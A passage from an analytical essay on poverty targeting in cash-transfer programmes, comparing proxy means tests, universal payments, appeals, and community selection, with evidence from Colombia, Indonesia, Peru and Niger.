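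The minister, Saifullah Yusuf, told parliament that the ministry had given the places to poorer people and that the total number of subsidised people had not fallen. By his figures, 54 million people in the poorer half of the population still had no subsidy, while about 15 million in the richer half, or without a rank, had one. If the ranks are right, moving places from the second group to the first lowers both errors. But this defence hardly addresses people whom the registry ranks wrongly, and a patient who misses dialysis cannot wait for a correction. After protests, the government restored coverage for three months while it checked the data, and automatically reactivated more than 100,000 people with serious illnesses. It could have checked the data and exempted these patients from the cuts before the cutoff date.

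### Would publishing the formula invite cheating?

Colombia's planning department has good evidence for its fear of manipulation. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover studied the first version of Sisbén. In its early years, many people thought an interview alone would bring benefits, and municipalities did more interviews around mayoral elections. After the exact formula became public in 1997, many households began to score just below 47, the cutoff for subsidised health insurance, and far fewer scored just above it.

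Honest answers would not produce such a jump. Camacho and Conover also found batches of interviews from the same municipality with nearly identical answers, and they found more manipulation where local elections were close. They estimated the cost at about 7% of the national health and social security budget.

This evidence points to local officials more than to applicants. Mayors controlled the interviewers, and once they knew the formula they could work out which answers would put a voter under the cutoff. Hiding the weights from applicants does little to prevent that kind of fraud if officials can still learn them. Colombia has since adopted some more direct safeguards. Interviewers' devices now record where each interview takes place, and an anti-fraud team compares answers with administrative records. Any auditor with the distribution of scores can also check for possible fraud by looking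 for a jump like the one at 47, whether or not the formula is public.

Applicants themselves seem to respond less. Abhijit Banerjee, Rema Hanna, Benjamin Olken and Sudarno Sumarto (2020) ran a nationwide experiment within the Indonesian government's targeting census of 25 million households. In randomly chosen provinces, the census also asked about flat-screen televisions and mobile phone SIM cards, which might have led people to think that owning these items would count against them. Six months later, households in those provinces reported fewer televisions in a separate survey, but the difference then faded. Television sales and actual SIM card ownership did not change.

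The experiment suggests that revealing which traits a government asks about causes some temporary underreporting and little change in what people buy. It did not test the effect of publishing the weights. A family that knows its refrigerator alone will disqualify it has a stronger motive to hide it, and neighbours or paid brokers could teach others to do the same over several years.

Governments can choose something between full publication and Colombia's refusal. They could show each household the data they hold on it and the traits that raised its score most, without revealing the weights. They could also give independent auditors the whole formula in confidence, and publish the old weights once a new version replaces them. López Solano's later guide, *Datos y dignidad*, treats the right to correct, complete and update one's data as a requirement for any social protection system. People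 can exercise that right without knowing the weights, provided that someone tells them what their record contains.

### What checks and appeals do to each error

With 300 places, the programme in the invented district reaches 180 of the 300 poor households and pays 120 that are not poor. Suppose an audit of recipients removes 40 of the non-poor households and, by mistake, 10 poor ones. If the programme leaves those 50 places empty, it reaches 170 poor households and pays 80 that are not poor. If it fills them with the next 50 households on the list, of which about 18 are poor, it reaches about 188 poor households and pays about 112 that are not.

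Appeals come from households that the system excluded. Suppose half of the 120 wrongly excluded households appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, which admits 48 households. Suppose 100 households that are not poor also appeal and 10% succeed, which admits 10 more. The programme can then either add 58 places or remove the 58 recipients with the highest predicted consumption, about 25 of whom are poor.

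| What the programme does | Recipients | Poor households reached | Exclusion error | Inclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 180 | 40% | 40% |
| Audits recipients, leaves places empty | 250 | 170 | 43% | 32% |
| Audits recipients, refills places | 300 | 188 | 37% | 37% |
| Hears appeals, adds places | 358 | 228 | 24% | 36% |
| Hears appeals, keeps 300 places | 300 | 203 | 32% | 32% |

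An audit that leaves the places empty looks successful if judged only by inclusion error or money saved, but it leaves 10 more poor households without help. Refilling the places reverses this effect, so the Indonesian minister's claim about reallocation matters, and a government that makes such a claim should publish the numbers.

Appeals lower the exclusion error in both rows. When the programme adds places, the inclusion error also falls if the share of poor people among successful appellants is above the 60% among existing recipients. The reviewers therefore have to distinguish poor appellants from non-poor ones. If they admitted all 160 appellants, the exclusion error would fall to 20% but the inclusion error would rise to 48%. With a fixed number of places, 25 poor households lose their payments to make room for successful appellants, so they need a right of appeal too.

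An appeal that only repeats the interview corrects wrong or outdated entries, but a household whose answers were accurate will get the same score. In the hypothetical country, a programme with as many places as there are poor households misses 36% of them even when every answer is true. To help those households, a reviewer needs permission to consider facts that the formula omits, such as debts or a technician's unsuccessful search for work. That discretion also lets local officials do favours, so a programme with a history like Colombia's would do well to use reviewers from outside the municipality and keep a record of their reasons.

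The figures also depend on half of the wrongly excluded households appealing. Few will if they never hear of the decision, do not know the reason or cannot afford the trip. The women in García and colleagues' groups who had stopped applying considered the bus fares, food and lost time, and expected to be refused. In Telangana, there were only about a quarter as many applications for a new check as cancelled cards. People in extreme poverty are often the least able to gather documents, so an appeals process that relies on them to come forward may mostly help those closer to the cutoff.

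Officials can shift part of this burden to themselves by continuing payments while they investigate. Under the cost rule, if missing a poor household is four times as bad as paying a non-poor one, they should end a payment only when they are more than 80% sure that the recipient is not poor. A shared surname in a vehicle register does not meet that standard, but a visit to the home might. Officials can also look for exclusion errors by visiting a random sample of the households they turned away each year and counting how many are poor. This would let them estimate the exclusion error while the programme runs.

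## Comparing a targeted programme with a universal one

A universal transfer avoids most of the errors caused by incomplete registries, outdated records and slow appeals, because it does not select recipients. A targeted programme becomes universal when officials raise the cutoff until everyone is covered. It then excludes nobody by design, and its inclusion error equals the non-poor share of the population, which is the highest inclusion error that any ranking better than a lottery can produce. That share is 70% in the invented district and 16% in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where 84% of people were extremely poor in the survey that Sahoo and colleagues used.

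To choose between a targeted programme and a universal one, officials need to know how often targeting picks the wrong households. The district's budget of $150 a day could pay 300 households $0.50 each or all 1,000 households $0.15 each. If the 300 places all went to poor households, targeting would clearly do more good. If officials chose the 300 households at random, the universal payment would do more good, because each extra cent is worth less to a household than the one before. With log utility (ρ = 1), the two programmes do equal good when the targeted one misses 59% of poor households. With ρ = 3, they do equal good when it misses 57%.

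The district's model misses 40% of poor households, and at that rate targeting does more good than a universal payment for the same money. The universal payment would do more good if a third of the 180 poor households the model selects never enrolled, because they were missing from the registry or gave up on the paperwork, and non-poor households took their places. The programme would then miss 60% of poor households.

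### The case for targeting

A targeted programme can pay each household more from the same budget. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* compares cash programmes across 65 countries. Programmes whose share of recipients from the poorest fifth of the population was 10 percentage points higher closed about 10 cents more of the poverty gap per dollar spent. This is partly arithmetic, since a dollar paid to someone above the poverty line cannot close any of the gap. The share of the whole population that a programme covered had almost no relation to how much of the gap it closed per dollar. Panama's conditional cash transfers were the most concentrated, with 83% of recipients in the poorest fifth, and closed 80 cents of the gap per dollar, but they covered only 27% of the poorest fifth.

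Hanna and Olken (2018), in *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers*, compared the two approaches using surveys of 263,705 households in Indonesia and 46,305 in Peru. They fitted each government's own proxy means test on half of each survey, with 82 traits in Indonesia and 72 in Peru, and applied it to the other half. The target group was the poorest 33% of households in Indonesia and the poorest 28% in Peru. The budgets matched those of two real programmes, $1.83 billion a year in Indonesia and $274 million in Peru. They then raised the cutoff step by step until it covered everyone, dividing the budget equally among the selected households each time. When the programme became universal, they added the money saved on targeting to the payments.

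To reach 80% of the target group, the programmes would have had to pay between 22% and 31% of households outside it. Because those households are the majority, between a third and a half of recipients would then have been inclusion errors. The payment per household also shrank steeply as coverage grew.

Hanna and Olken chose a point on the scale by adding up every household's welfare, including that of households that received no payment, using the constant relative risk aversion formula with a ρ of 3. The next table shows the best programme for each country. Hanna and Olken's inclusion errors, 7.4% and 6.4%, are shares of households outside the target group. The table gives them as shares of recipients instead.

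| | Indonesia | Peru |
|---|---|---|
| Target group | 33% | 28% |
| Best coverage | 19% | 18% |
| Exclusion error | 58% | 52% |
| Inclusion error | 26% | 26% |

Each recipient of the best programme got more than five times what a universal payment would have given. The best programme deliberately left out over half of its target group, because the gain from large payments to the very poorest outweighed the loss to everyone else. Setting ρ to 1 or 5 led to similar conclusions. Coverage was higher in the invented district, where all poor households have the same consumption, so a programme gains nothing by finding the poorest among them.

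The simulation favours targeting in some ways. It scores every household with fresh data, and Hanna and Olken accept that real errors may be higher. It also ignores eligible households that never enrol. They acknowledge that targeting can be unfair too. When the programme paid 30–40% of the households outside the target group, two households with nearly the same consumption received different eligibility decisions about 20% of the time in Peru and 30% in Indonesia.

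Taxes also change the comparison. Where most people pay income tax, a government can make a universal payment and take it back from better-off people. But 87.5% of employed people in Indonesia and 79% in Peru earned too little to pay income tax, so someone at the 70th percentile would keep as much of the payment as someone at the 5th. Consumption taxes reach more people and supply more than half of tax revenue in low- and middle-income countries. In the district, if poor households live on $1.50 a day and the others on $3.00, a flat consumption tax of 5.9% would raise the $150. After tax, a universal payment leaves each poor household 6 cents a day better off and each non-poor household 3 cents worse off, so the households counted as inclusion errors are net contributors. With 300 targeted places, a selected poor household gains 41 cents and a poor household that the model misses loses 9.

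### The cost of nearly ending extreme poverty

Hanna and Olken asked how to spend a small fixed budget. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* instead estimates the budget needed to cut the extreme poverty rate, at the $2.15 line, to 1% in each of 34 countries that contain 76% of the world's extremely poor people. In that paper, Sahoo and colleagues trained their transfer rules on 60% of each survey to minimise the poverty gap, and measured the cost on the rest. The first two amounts in the next table come directly from the paper, and the others follow from the ratios it reports.

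| Policy | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Perfect information about every household | $52 billion |
| Payments that vary with household traits | $211 billion |
| One payment size per country, for selected households | $293 billion |
| Payments that vary only by region and between town and country | $306 billion |
| The same supplement for everyone in a country | $370 billion |
| $2.15 a day for everyone | $1.1 trillion |

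The targeted policy's $211 billion is 19% of what a universal basic income at the poverty line would cost, but this comparison makes targeting look better than it is. Paying everyone $2.15 a day would end extreme poverty, while the targeted policy leaves 1% of people poor, and the last few poor households are the most expensive to find. Sahoo and colleagues note that ending extreme poverty entirely would take something close to a universal basic income. The fairer comparison is with the universal supplement, which gives everyone in a country the same smaller amount and also leaves 1% of people poor. The targeted policy costs 57% as much as that supplement.

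The targeted policy costs four times as much as it would with perfect information, so only about a quarter of the money closes the poverty gap. The rest goes to people who are not poor or lifts poor people further above the poverty line than necessary. This cost ratio ranged from 1.3 to 14.7 across countries. It is generally lower where poverty is widespread, because almost any payment there reaches a poor person. For the same reason, the universal supplement cost little more than the targeted policy in some of the poorest countries.

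These targeted policies are much broader than Hanna and Olken's best programmes. In Togo, the policies withhold payments mainly from households whose traits reliably show that they are above the poverty line. Budget size explains much of the difference. Small budgets favoured large payments to few households in the Ethiopian simulation too, but a programme with enough money to nearly end poverty has to pay almost everyone who might be poor. A researcher can therefore support narrow targeting for Indonesia's existing budget and a nearly universal programme for a much larger one.

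The required budgets far exceed what these governments spend now. The targeted policy would cost 16% of GDP in the average country, more than twice what it receives in aid. Worldwide, cutting the poverty rate to 1% would cost $304 billion a year, or 0.28% of global GDP. The estimates assume fresh data and leave out the cost of running the programmes. They also assume that every eligible household collects its money, but in real programmes some do not.

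### The case for universal payments

In *Hit and Miss*, Kidd and Athias (2020) extended the Development Pathways review to 42 schemes and registries in 25 countries, using surveys that asked households about the benefits they received. Their error rates therefore include errors caused by missed registrations, favouritism and lost paperwork as well as by the formula.

As in the earlier review, their main denominator depends on each scheme's coverage, so the intended recipients of a scheme that reaches 14% of households are the poorest 14%. For a scheme limited to families with children or older people, they compare only households in that category. For a universal scheme, the intended recipients are everyone in the category. Their other measure is the share of the category's poorest fifth that a scheme misses. The next table adds what a lottery would have scored on the main measure and the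 lowest possible score on the other measure at each scheme's coverage.

| Scheme | Coverage | Exclusion error | Same coverage by lottery | Poorest fifth missed | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Bolsa Família | 14% | 44% | 86% | 51% | 30% |
| Philippines, Pantawid | 23% | 48% | 77% | 46% | 0% |
| Kenya, Hunger Safety Net | 20% | 70% | 80% | 69% | 0% |
| Guatemala, Mi Bono Seguro | 7% | 96% | 93% | 95% | 65% |
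| Rwanda, public works | 2% | 97% | 98% | 98% | 90% |
| South Africa, Child Support Grant | 71% | 13% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Mongolia, Child Money (universal) | 98% | 2% | – | 1% | 0% |

Among schemes covering less than a quarter of their category, Brazil's did best. It relies on incomes that applicants declare, and it still missed 44% of its intended recipients. Only six of the 29 narrow schemes and registries reached more than half of their intended recipients. Kidd and Athias call this a mass failure of poverty targeting and conclude that accurate targeting is impossible in low- and middle-income countries.

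Their figures support a more limited conclusion, that some governments may be able to target well while others may do better without targeting. They report a strong correlation between higher coverage and lower errors, but a lottery would produce one too, since its exclusion error falls by one percentage point for each point of coverage. Rwanda's scheme paid 2% of households, so even perfect selection would have missed 90% of the poorest fifth. The quality of targeting also varies widely between countries, with Brazil doing far better than chance and Guatemala no better.

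*Measurement and Interpretation*, part of the World Bank's book on targeting, raises three objections to error counts of this kind. They give near misses around the cutoff, which are common and do little harm, as much weight as mistakes about the very poorest. Household surveys can also miss recipients of small programmes. And the surveys rank households by consumption or income per person, so if a programme defined need differently, its selections look worse than they were.

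The objection about small programmes is convincing, and it makes the 96% and 97% figures the least reliable in *Hit and Miss*. The objection about near misses doesn't explain the results in Brazil, where Bolsa Família missed 48% of the poorest 5% of households, who were far below the cutoff. Programme administrators also choose flattering measures. Kidd and Athias cite a World Bank claim that 70% of recipients of Indonesia's Program Keluarga Harapan were in the poorest 40% of the population, and another study in which the scheme missed 93% of its target group. Both can be true of a small programme, because the first figure is a share of recipients and the second is a share of the target group.

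Kidd and Athias also object to the idea of a fixed group called "the poor". Households' places in the ranking can change dramatically within a year or two, and most people in low- and middle-income countries live on less than $5 or $10 a day. These frequent changes are a good reason to pay more households than are poor at any one moment, but they are weaker evidence that selection is pointless, because targeting errors in four African countries grew by less than two percentage points for each year the data aged.

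Both sides have a stake in the dispute. The World Bank advises governments on targeted programmes and lends money for them. Development Pathways has long argued for universal ones, and Act Church of Sweden helped pay for *Hit and Miss*.

### Whether wider programmes win bigger budgets

Comparisons on a fixed budget leave out politics. The economist Amartya Sen warned in 1995 that benefits meant only for poor people often end up as poor benefits, because the recipients lack the political power to defend them. *Is More for the Poor Less for the Poor?* (Gelbach and Pritchett, 2002) models this idea with a policymaker who can use a targeted transfer and a universal one. If the budget is fixed, all the money should go into the targeted transfer. But if voters set the budget by majority, a middle-income voter gains nothing from a targeted transfer and votes for a small one, so the poor can end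 up with less than a universal transfer would have given them.

The argument depends on how much the budget would grow. In the district, a universal payment would need a 13% larger budget to match the best targeted programme with a ρ of 1, and a 34% larger one with a ρ of 3. If only poor households' gains count, the increases would be about 106% and 64%, respectively. In the 34 countries that Sahoo and colleagues studied, the universal supplement costs about 75% more than the targeted policy.

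The best-known evidence for the argument comes from the sociologists Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme, who found in 1998 that rich democracies relying more on targeting reduced poverty less. *Paradoxes Lost and Found*, a reassessment of what they called the paradox of redistribution, counts their article among the most important in recent social policy research. Later data have not supported the pattern well. The link between targeting and redistribution has become weak and varies with the method used, and old-age pensions account for much of it. The most redistributive countries also run programmes aimed closely at poor people.

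Margaret Grosh, a co-author of the 1995 study that proposed proxy means tests, reviews the evidence in *Does Universality Increase Budgets*, an essay in the World Bank's book. Some of it supports Gelbach and Pritchett. In Britain, for example, the National Health Service, which serves everyone, has broader public support than targeted benefits. But a study of European tax and benefit systems found that although more targeted systems spent somewhat less, poor people did not lose out as a result. Voters may also support benefits they do not receive, because they have poorer relatives or fear losing their jobs, and they vote for parties rather than single policies.

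In Brazil, mayors seeking re-election did better if their town's Bolsa Escola, a school grant for poor families, had no publicised inclusion errors. Exclusion errors did not reduce their vote, perhaps because the federal government set the number of places. This fits with programme administrators monitoring inclusion errors more closely, and a government that wants public support therefore has a motive to set the cutoff too low.

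Almost all this evidence comes from comparing countries, and countries whose voters already favour redistribution may be the ones that choose universal benefits. Evidence from poorer countries is thin. Surveys in Latin America suggest that spending on the poor can increase support for redistribution there, because it gives informal workers a stake in a welfare system that had left them out. A budget increase of 13% seems possible, but a 75% increase would need much stronger evidence than researchers have found so far.

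Universal payments are also rare. Grosh counts universal child allowances in 21 countries and universal pensions in 19, but no country with a permanent, fully tax-financed basic income. On 26 November 2025 the Marshall Islands made the first payment, $201.92, of a quarterly income for every citizen living there (Johnson, 2025, *Marshall Islands abuzz over universal basic income program*). But trust funds and foreign grants support much of the country's public spending, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, so the scheme provides little evidence about whether taxpayers elsewhere would fund a basic income.

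### The cost of selecting, work and stigma

Targeting costs little relative to the budget of a large programme, though supporters of universal payments often cite its expense. Hanna and Olken put the cost at 0.8% of the transfer budget in Indonesia and 1.7% in Peru. Kidd and Athias give a higher figure for Indonesia's survey, $100 million in 2015, which would raise the country's share to about 2% if the data lasted three years. The World Bank's book estimates the cost at 1–3% of benefits for most large registries and 7–8% in low-income countries, where the systems are new.

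Small programmes can pay far more for targeting. Kenya's Hunger Safety Net spent about $26 on each household it surveyed, or roughly $130 per recipient, since it selects about a fifth of households in its area. A universal programme avoids the interviews, but it still needs a list without duplicates and a way to deliver the money. Payment companies often charge 1–3% of the amount for delivery.

Targeting might also discourage work, because a family that earns more may lose its payment. Hanna and Olken express this as a tax rate, calculated by multiplying the payment by the fall in the chance of selection for each extra dollar of income. In the hypothetical country with median consumption of $3.00 and a cutoff of $2.40, the chance of selection falls from 47% for a household living on $2.00 to 23% for one living on $3.00. A payment of $0.50 then acts like a tax of about 12% on that extra dollar.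 A more accurate formula would concentrate the fall in a narrower range of incomes and raise the tax rate there, so reducing both errors can worsen incentives to work.

The evidence so far suggests that cash programmes have little effect on how much people work. Hanna, Olken and their colleagues re-examined randomised trials of seven government cash programmes in developing countries, whose payments were worth 4–20% of household consumption, and found no systematic evidence that people worked less. Those trials mostly test whether having more money makes people work less, and are less informative about whether people work less for fear of losing eligibility, which Hanna and Olken leave to future research. Universal payments remove that fear but need higher taxes, and where few people pay income tax, those few would face much higher rates.

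Kidd and Athias write that targeted programmes are more likely to stigmatise recipients and divide communities, but they give no figures, and the World Bank's book says that the effects on stigma and social cohesion are the hardest to quantify. A universal payment has a clearer advantage in transparency, because everyone knows they are entitled to it and a local official cannot easily claim that someone is not on the list. Governments can give targeted recipients some of the same protection. In an Indonesian experiment, mailing identification cards to eligible households increased the subsidised rice they received by 26%.

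### Who misses a universal payment

Universal programmes also have exclusion errors in practice. Georgia's universal pension missed 1% of its intended recipients and Mongolia's child benefit 2%, but Bolivia's pension and school stipend each missed 8%. The people missed in Georgia were mostly near the top of the income ranking and may not have wanted the money, while those missed in Bolivia were spread fairly evenly from poorest to richest. Kidd and Athias suggest that some had no identity card or birth certificate, had not heard of the scheme, or had a disability that made applying difficult.

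Covering everyone would be harder still in countries where many people have no bank account or postal address. The Lowy Institute notes that many residents of the Marshall Islands' outer atolls have limited access to banking. A government comparing programmes should therefore assume a realistic exclusion error rate for the universal one, perhaps 8%, rather than zero.

Some obstacles help direct money to poor people. In another Indonesian experiment, households had to apply for a cash transfer in person instead of waiting for an interviewer to visit. Applying took about three hours, and many better-off families did not apply. The households selected were about 20% poorer than those selected through automatic visits. A long or complicated form can have the opposite effect, because it deters people who read poorly.

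### Categorical, regional and affluence-tested payments

A categorical transfer, such as a pension for everyone over 65, is a simpler option between a narrow proxy means test and a payment for everyone. The pension needs only proof of age. Its exclusion error depends heavily on which households are in the denominator. Suppose 120 of the district's 300 poor households include someone over 65. A pension that reached all 120 would have no exclusion error by Kidd and Athias's measure, which covers only households with older people. Measured against all poor households, its exclusion error would be 60%.

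Child benefits reach a larger share of households in much of Africa, where most households have children, than in eastern Europe. Adding pensions and disability benefits would reach more households at a higher cost, but households of working-age adults without children may still get nothing.

Some governments add a further test to a category such as old age. Mexico and Vietnam have paid social pensions only to older people who had no other state pension. Together, the two kinds of pension should have covered all older people, but the social pensions missed 40% and 48% of the people they were meant for, so a simple rule does not guarantee good delivery.

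South Africa excludes the better off instead of trying to find the poorest. Grant applicants declare their income, and those with formal jobs show a payslip. The Old Age Grant reaches 84% of its category with an exclusion error of 8%, and neither it nor the Child Support Grant missed a measurable share of the poorest fifth. This affluence test depends on a formal economy that produces records of high incomes. It also saves less than a narrow programme would, since a child grant with 71% coverage costs only 29% less than one that pays the same amount to every child.

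Regional payments avoid household interviews. In the 34-country estimates, varying payments only by region and between urban and rural areas cost 45% more than using household traits, but about 17% less than the universal supplement. Regional payments can work especially well where nearly everyone is poor. Kenya's Hunger Safety Net operates in four such counties, where selecting households by a proxy means test and community choices did only modestly better than a lottery. Smaller payments to every household there might have done as much good and would have saved the cost of the survey. However, regional rules entirely miss poor people in better-off places.

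### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of these disputes are about facts, and better data could settle them. Researchers could use a survey that includes enough of a running programme's recipients to measure how many eligible families it misses. They could find out whether wider coverage raises budgets by following countries before and after they change their rules. How people respond to the risk of losing a benefit is also a factual question.

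Perfect data would not settle other disputes. Hanna and Olken's best programme for Indonesia misses 58% of its target group, and Kidd and Athias regard error rates of that size as failure. The two sides could agree on the number and still disagree about the programme, because anyone who believes in a right to a minimum income will reject paying some poor households more by paying others nothing.

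People also disagree about whether paying someone above the poverty line is an error. Kidd and Athias argue that a universal pension may recognise what people have contributed over a lifetime, in which case no older person receives it by mistake. If the pension is meant to reduce poverty, it has a high inclusion error. Researchers can use surveys to estimate what each purpose costs, but not to decide which one the pension should serve.

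Whether a parliament would vote more money for a universal benefit is a question of fact, though a hard one to answer. Advisers also have to judge whether to accept the finance ministry's limit or argue against it. The choice of poverty line is a matter of judgement too. In many countries, most of the money in a universal programme goes to people who are not poor if the line is $2.15 a day, but to people who are poor if it is $10 a day.

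A minister can accept all the estimates that favour targeting and still choose the universal payment, if they would take a smaller total welfare gain to avoid turning away any poor household.

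## Deciding who sets the tradeoff

A minister who chooses the universal payment for that reason knowingly makes a value judgement, and an analyst who sets a cutoff makes one too, often without noticing. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot avoid such judgements. Evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, a manufacturer should want much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

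Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. In targeting, the hypothesis is that a particular household is poor. The rule for setting cutoffs applies Rudner's point, because the worse it is to miss a poor household, the less sure officials need to be that a household is poor before paying it.

### Can analysts leave the decision to others?

In 1956 Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. He added that many decisions may depend on the same hypothesis, and that a mistake does more harm in some than in others, so no single standard of proof would suit them all.

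Rudner had anticipated the first point. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%, and must again judge whether the evidence is good enough. His reply is not fully convincing, because people can give a best estimate without vouching for it. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele agrees with critics who fault Rudner's argument, but maintains that, for practical reasons, scientists who advise governments still have to make value judgements.

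Colombia's Sisbén comes close to Jeffrey's division of labour, because the planning department supplies the score and each programme chooses its own cutoff. A health subsidy can therefore have a more generous cutoff than a cash transfer, which makes sense if missing treatment does more harm than missing a small payment. But when the department switched to predicting earning capacity, an unemployed technician could lose several benefits at once, even though no programme had moved its cutoff.

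Giving officials probabilities instead of scores would not solve this problem, because choosing the label and the loss function already involves judgements. In Tanzania, the choice of consumption questionnaire alone changed coverage by 14 percentage points, and a minister who sees only one model would not know this.

Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, traces the debate to philosophers of the 1950s and 1960s who noticed that values enter even into how scientists weigh evidence. Douglas's own work on inductive risk shows that values also enter earlier, when researchers classify their data. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists disagreed about which slides showed tumours, and anyone classifying a borderline slide risked either a false alarm or a missed danger. An analyst in poverty targeting faces a similar choice when a household's survey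 answers look implausible. Douglas argues that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but may not replace evidence. An analyst may build a cautious model because missing poor families is serious, but may not lower a region's estimated poverty to fit the budget.

Analysts make value judgements, but that does not entitle them to make every such judgement. They also cannot refer every choice to a minister, because five choices with two options each already produce 32 possible models. A workable rule would be to rerun the model with the alternative option and count the households that gain or lose a place. If adjusting for children's smaller needs changes 2% of recipients, the analyst can decide and record the reason, but if it changes 15%, someone with political responsibility should choose.

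### Officials, donors, parliaments and judges

Analysts understand the tradeoff best, but nobody elected them and they don't live with the results. Private companies also bring records that they collected for other purposes. *Chosen by a Secret Algorithm*, an article from CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University, reports that Colombia's government obtained access to databases from the credit bureaus Experian and TransUnion for its pandemic payments. Credit records contain little about people who have never had a loan. Joan López, a researcher at Karisma, told CHRGJ's audience that the government wanted to "avoid having political discussions about who should be eligible". This is López's interpretation, but whatever officials intended, the design left little room for discussion.

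Social ministries know their programmes and answer to an elected government. However, the finance ministry often fixes the number of places through its budget before they can decide anything, and central selection can provoke political resistance as well as misidentify the poor. Indonesia's cash programme of 2005–06 aimed at the poorest third of households. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) cites World Bank estimates that 45% of the money went to households that were not poor and 47% of the poor received nothing. When the government revived the programme in 2008, more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part because of anger over the lists of recipients.

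Donors have a good claim to decide what their money is for. In Cox's Bazar, GiveDirectly set the goal of reaching the poorest 21%, as Aiken and colleagues explain in a presentation of their study. The researchers chose the welfare function, and they acknowledge that weighting the poorest less heavily would have made accuracy matter less and phone records look better. The donors' claim is weaker when a lender finances a national system that a government will run for decades. The World Bank supported both Jordan's Takaful and Niger's cash transfers, but families turned away by these programs have no vote in its decisions.

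A parliament can set the budget and the tradeoff together, and voters can remove its members. India's parliament did something like this in the National Food Security Act of 2013, which provides subsidised grain for up to 75% of the rural population and 50% of the urban population. Parliament publicly decided how generous the programme would be, and the states chose the households. But the government kept using the 2011 census to calculate the number of places as the population grew. Legislators also have to please voters, who may notice inclusion errors more than exclusion errors, as they seem to have done in Brazil. Even so, a parliament has the best claim to decide the target group, the budget and roughly how much worse one error is than the other, though it is badly placed to choose a loss function.

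Judges can protect people whom a majority overlooks, but they hear only the cases people bring, and the Colombian and Indian rulings came years after the harm. Judges also usually lack grounds to say whether missing a poor household is twice or four times as bad as paying a non-poor one. They are better at enforcing fair procedure. Fundacion Karisma's *Data for dignity* (2022) draws partly on Constitutional Court judgments for its five requirements for Colombia's social data systems: inclusion, non-discrimination, transparency, accountability and participation. A government could meet all five with quite different cutoffs.

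### What Indonesian villagers chose

Residents can claim that they know better than any of these bodies who is poor, and that they should have a say in what "poor" means. Alatas and colleagues worked with the Indonesian government to test both claims in 640 villages, using one neighbourhood of about 54 households in each. They randomly assigned each village to one of three ways of choosing who would get a single payment of about $3.

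In 209 villages, government staff visited every household and applied a proxy means test with 49 indicators. In 214, residents met and ranked their neighbours by telling a facilitator where to place each household's card along a string that ran from "poorest" to "most well-off". In the remaining 217, residents ranked households the same way, and staff then applied the proxy means test to the households ranked poorest. The government had fixed the number of places at about 30% of households, so the residents decided who should be paid but not how many.

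Alatas and colleagues counted a household as poor if it consumed less than about $2 per person per day, adjusted for price differences between countries. The inclusion errors in the table are approximate because the original figures are shares of non-poor households. Agreement is a correlation between rankings.

| | Proxy means test | Residents | Residents, then test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households misclassified | 30% | 33% | 33% |
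| Exclusion error | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Exclusion error among the very poor | 48% | 47% | 47% |
| Inclusion error | 41% | 48% | 46% |
| Agreement with consumption | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Agreement with neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Agreement with households' own assessments | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Complaints in each village's comment box | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The residents were slightly worse than the proxy means test at identifying households with low consumption, mostly because they included more households just above the poverty line. They were no worse at identifying the very poor. In a simulation with monthly payments of 100,000 rupiah (about $10), the proxy means test cut the poverty rate from 33.9% to 31.5% and the residents' choices cut it to 32.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Residents were more satisfied with their own lists and wanted fewer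 changes to them.

The residents' rankings may have differed from consumption because residents didn't know how much their neighbours consumed, or because they cared about something else. If they lacked information, the government would be right to overrule them. Alatas and colleagues found more evidence that residents cared about something else. Residents' private rankings contained information about consumption that the proxy means test missed. Among households with the same consumption per person, residents ranked widows about 10 percentage points poorer. They ranked larger households as better off, presumably because people who live together share costs. They also ranked families with relatives among the local leaders as richer, perhaps because such families can get help in a crisis.

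The meetings did not simply reflect the leaders' interests. In half of the villages where residents did the ranking, the organisers invited only a few leaders, and the error rates were the same as in the open meetings. Leaders and their relatives were about seven percentage points less likely to receive money when residents chose than under the proxy means test. Holding meetings in the daytime raised the share of households represented by women by about ten percentage points but did not change the results. Fatigue may have mattered more, as the first household ranked was 5.6 percentage points less likely to be misclassified than the last, although this result is only marginally significant.

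Alatas and colleagues see no strong case for overruling the villagers in favor of the consumption measure. But each village ranks only its own households, so two equally poor families in different villages can get different decisions. That gives a national government one good reason to hesitate to rely on village rankings, since a parliament that wants to treat those families alike needs a common standard.

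A $3 payment might also be too small to tempt anyone to cheat. In *Community Targeting at Scale*, Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues address this with a later experiment with payments worth almost $1,000 over six years, and with a pandemic programme in which village governments chose more than eight million households. Community selection favoured poorer households in both. A household with twice the consumption of another had 59% lower odds of being chosen in the original experiment, 68% lower in the high-stakes experiment and 38% lower in the pandemic programme. The last figure is lower partly because the programme excluded families already receiving aid, including many of the poorest. Residents in the high-stakes experiment again preferred community selection to the proxy means test.

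These results largely answer the objection about small stakes. In the high-stakes villages, however, facilitators first showed residents a list from the proxy means test that filled about three quarters of the places, and residents then added and removed names. The team also includes most of the researchers from the first experiment, and all the evidence comes from Indonesia.

### Niger preferred the formula

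Villagers in Niger reacted differently. *Efficiency, Legitimacy, and Impacts of Targeting Methods* (Premand and Schnitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in a national programme that paid about $17 a month for two years. The researchers randomly assigned 318 villages to community selection, a proxy means test, or a formula that predicted which households were short of food. In the villages using community selection, an assembly chose three committees of five people, each committee ranked the households separately, and the programme averaged the rankings.

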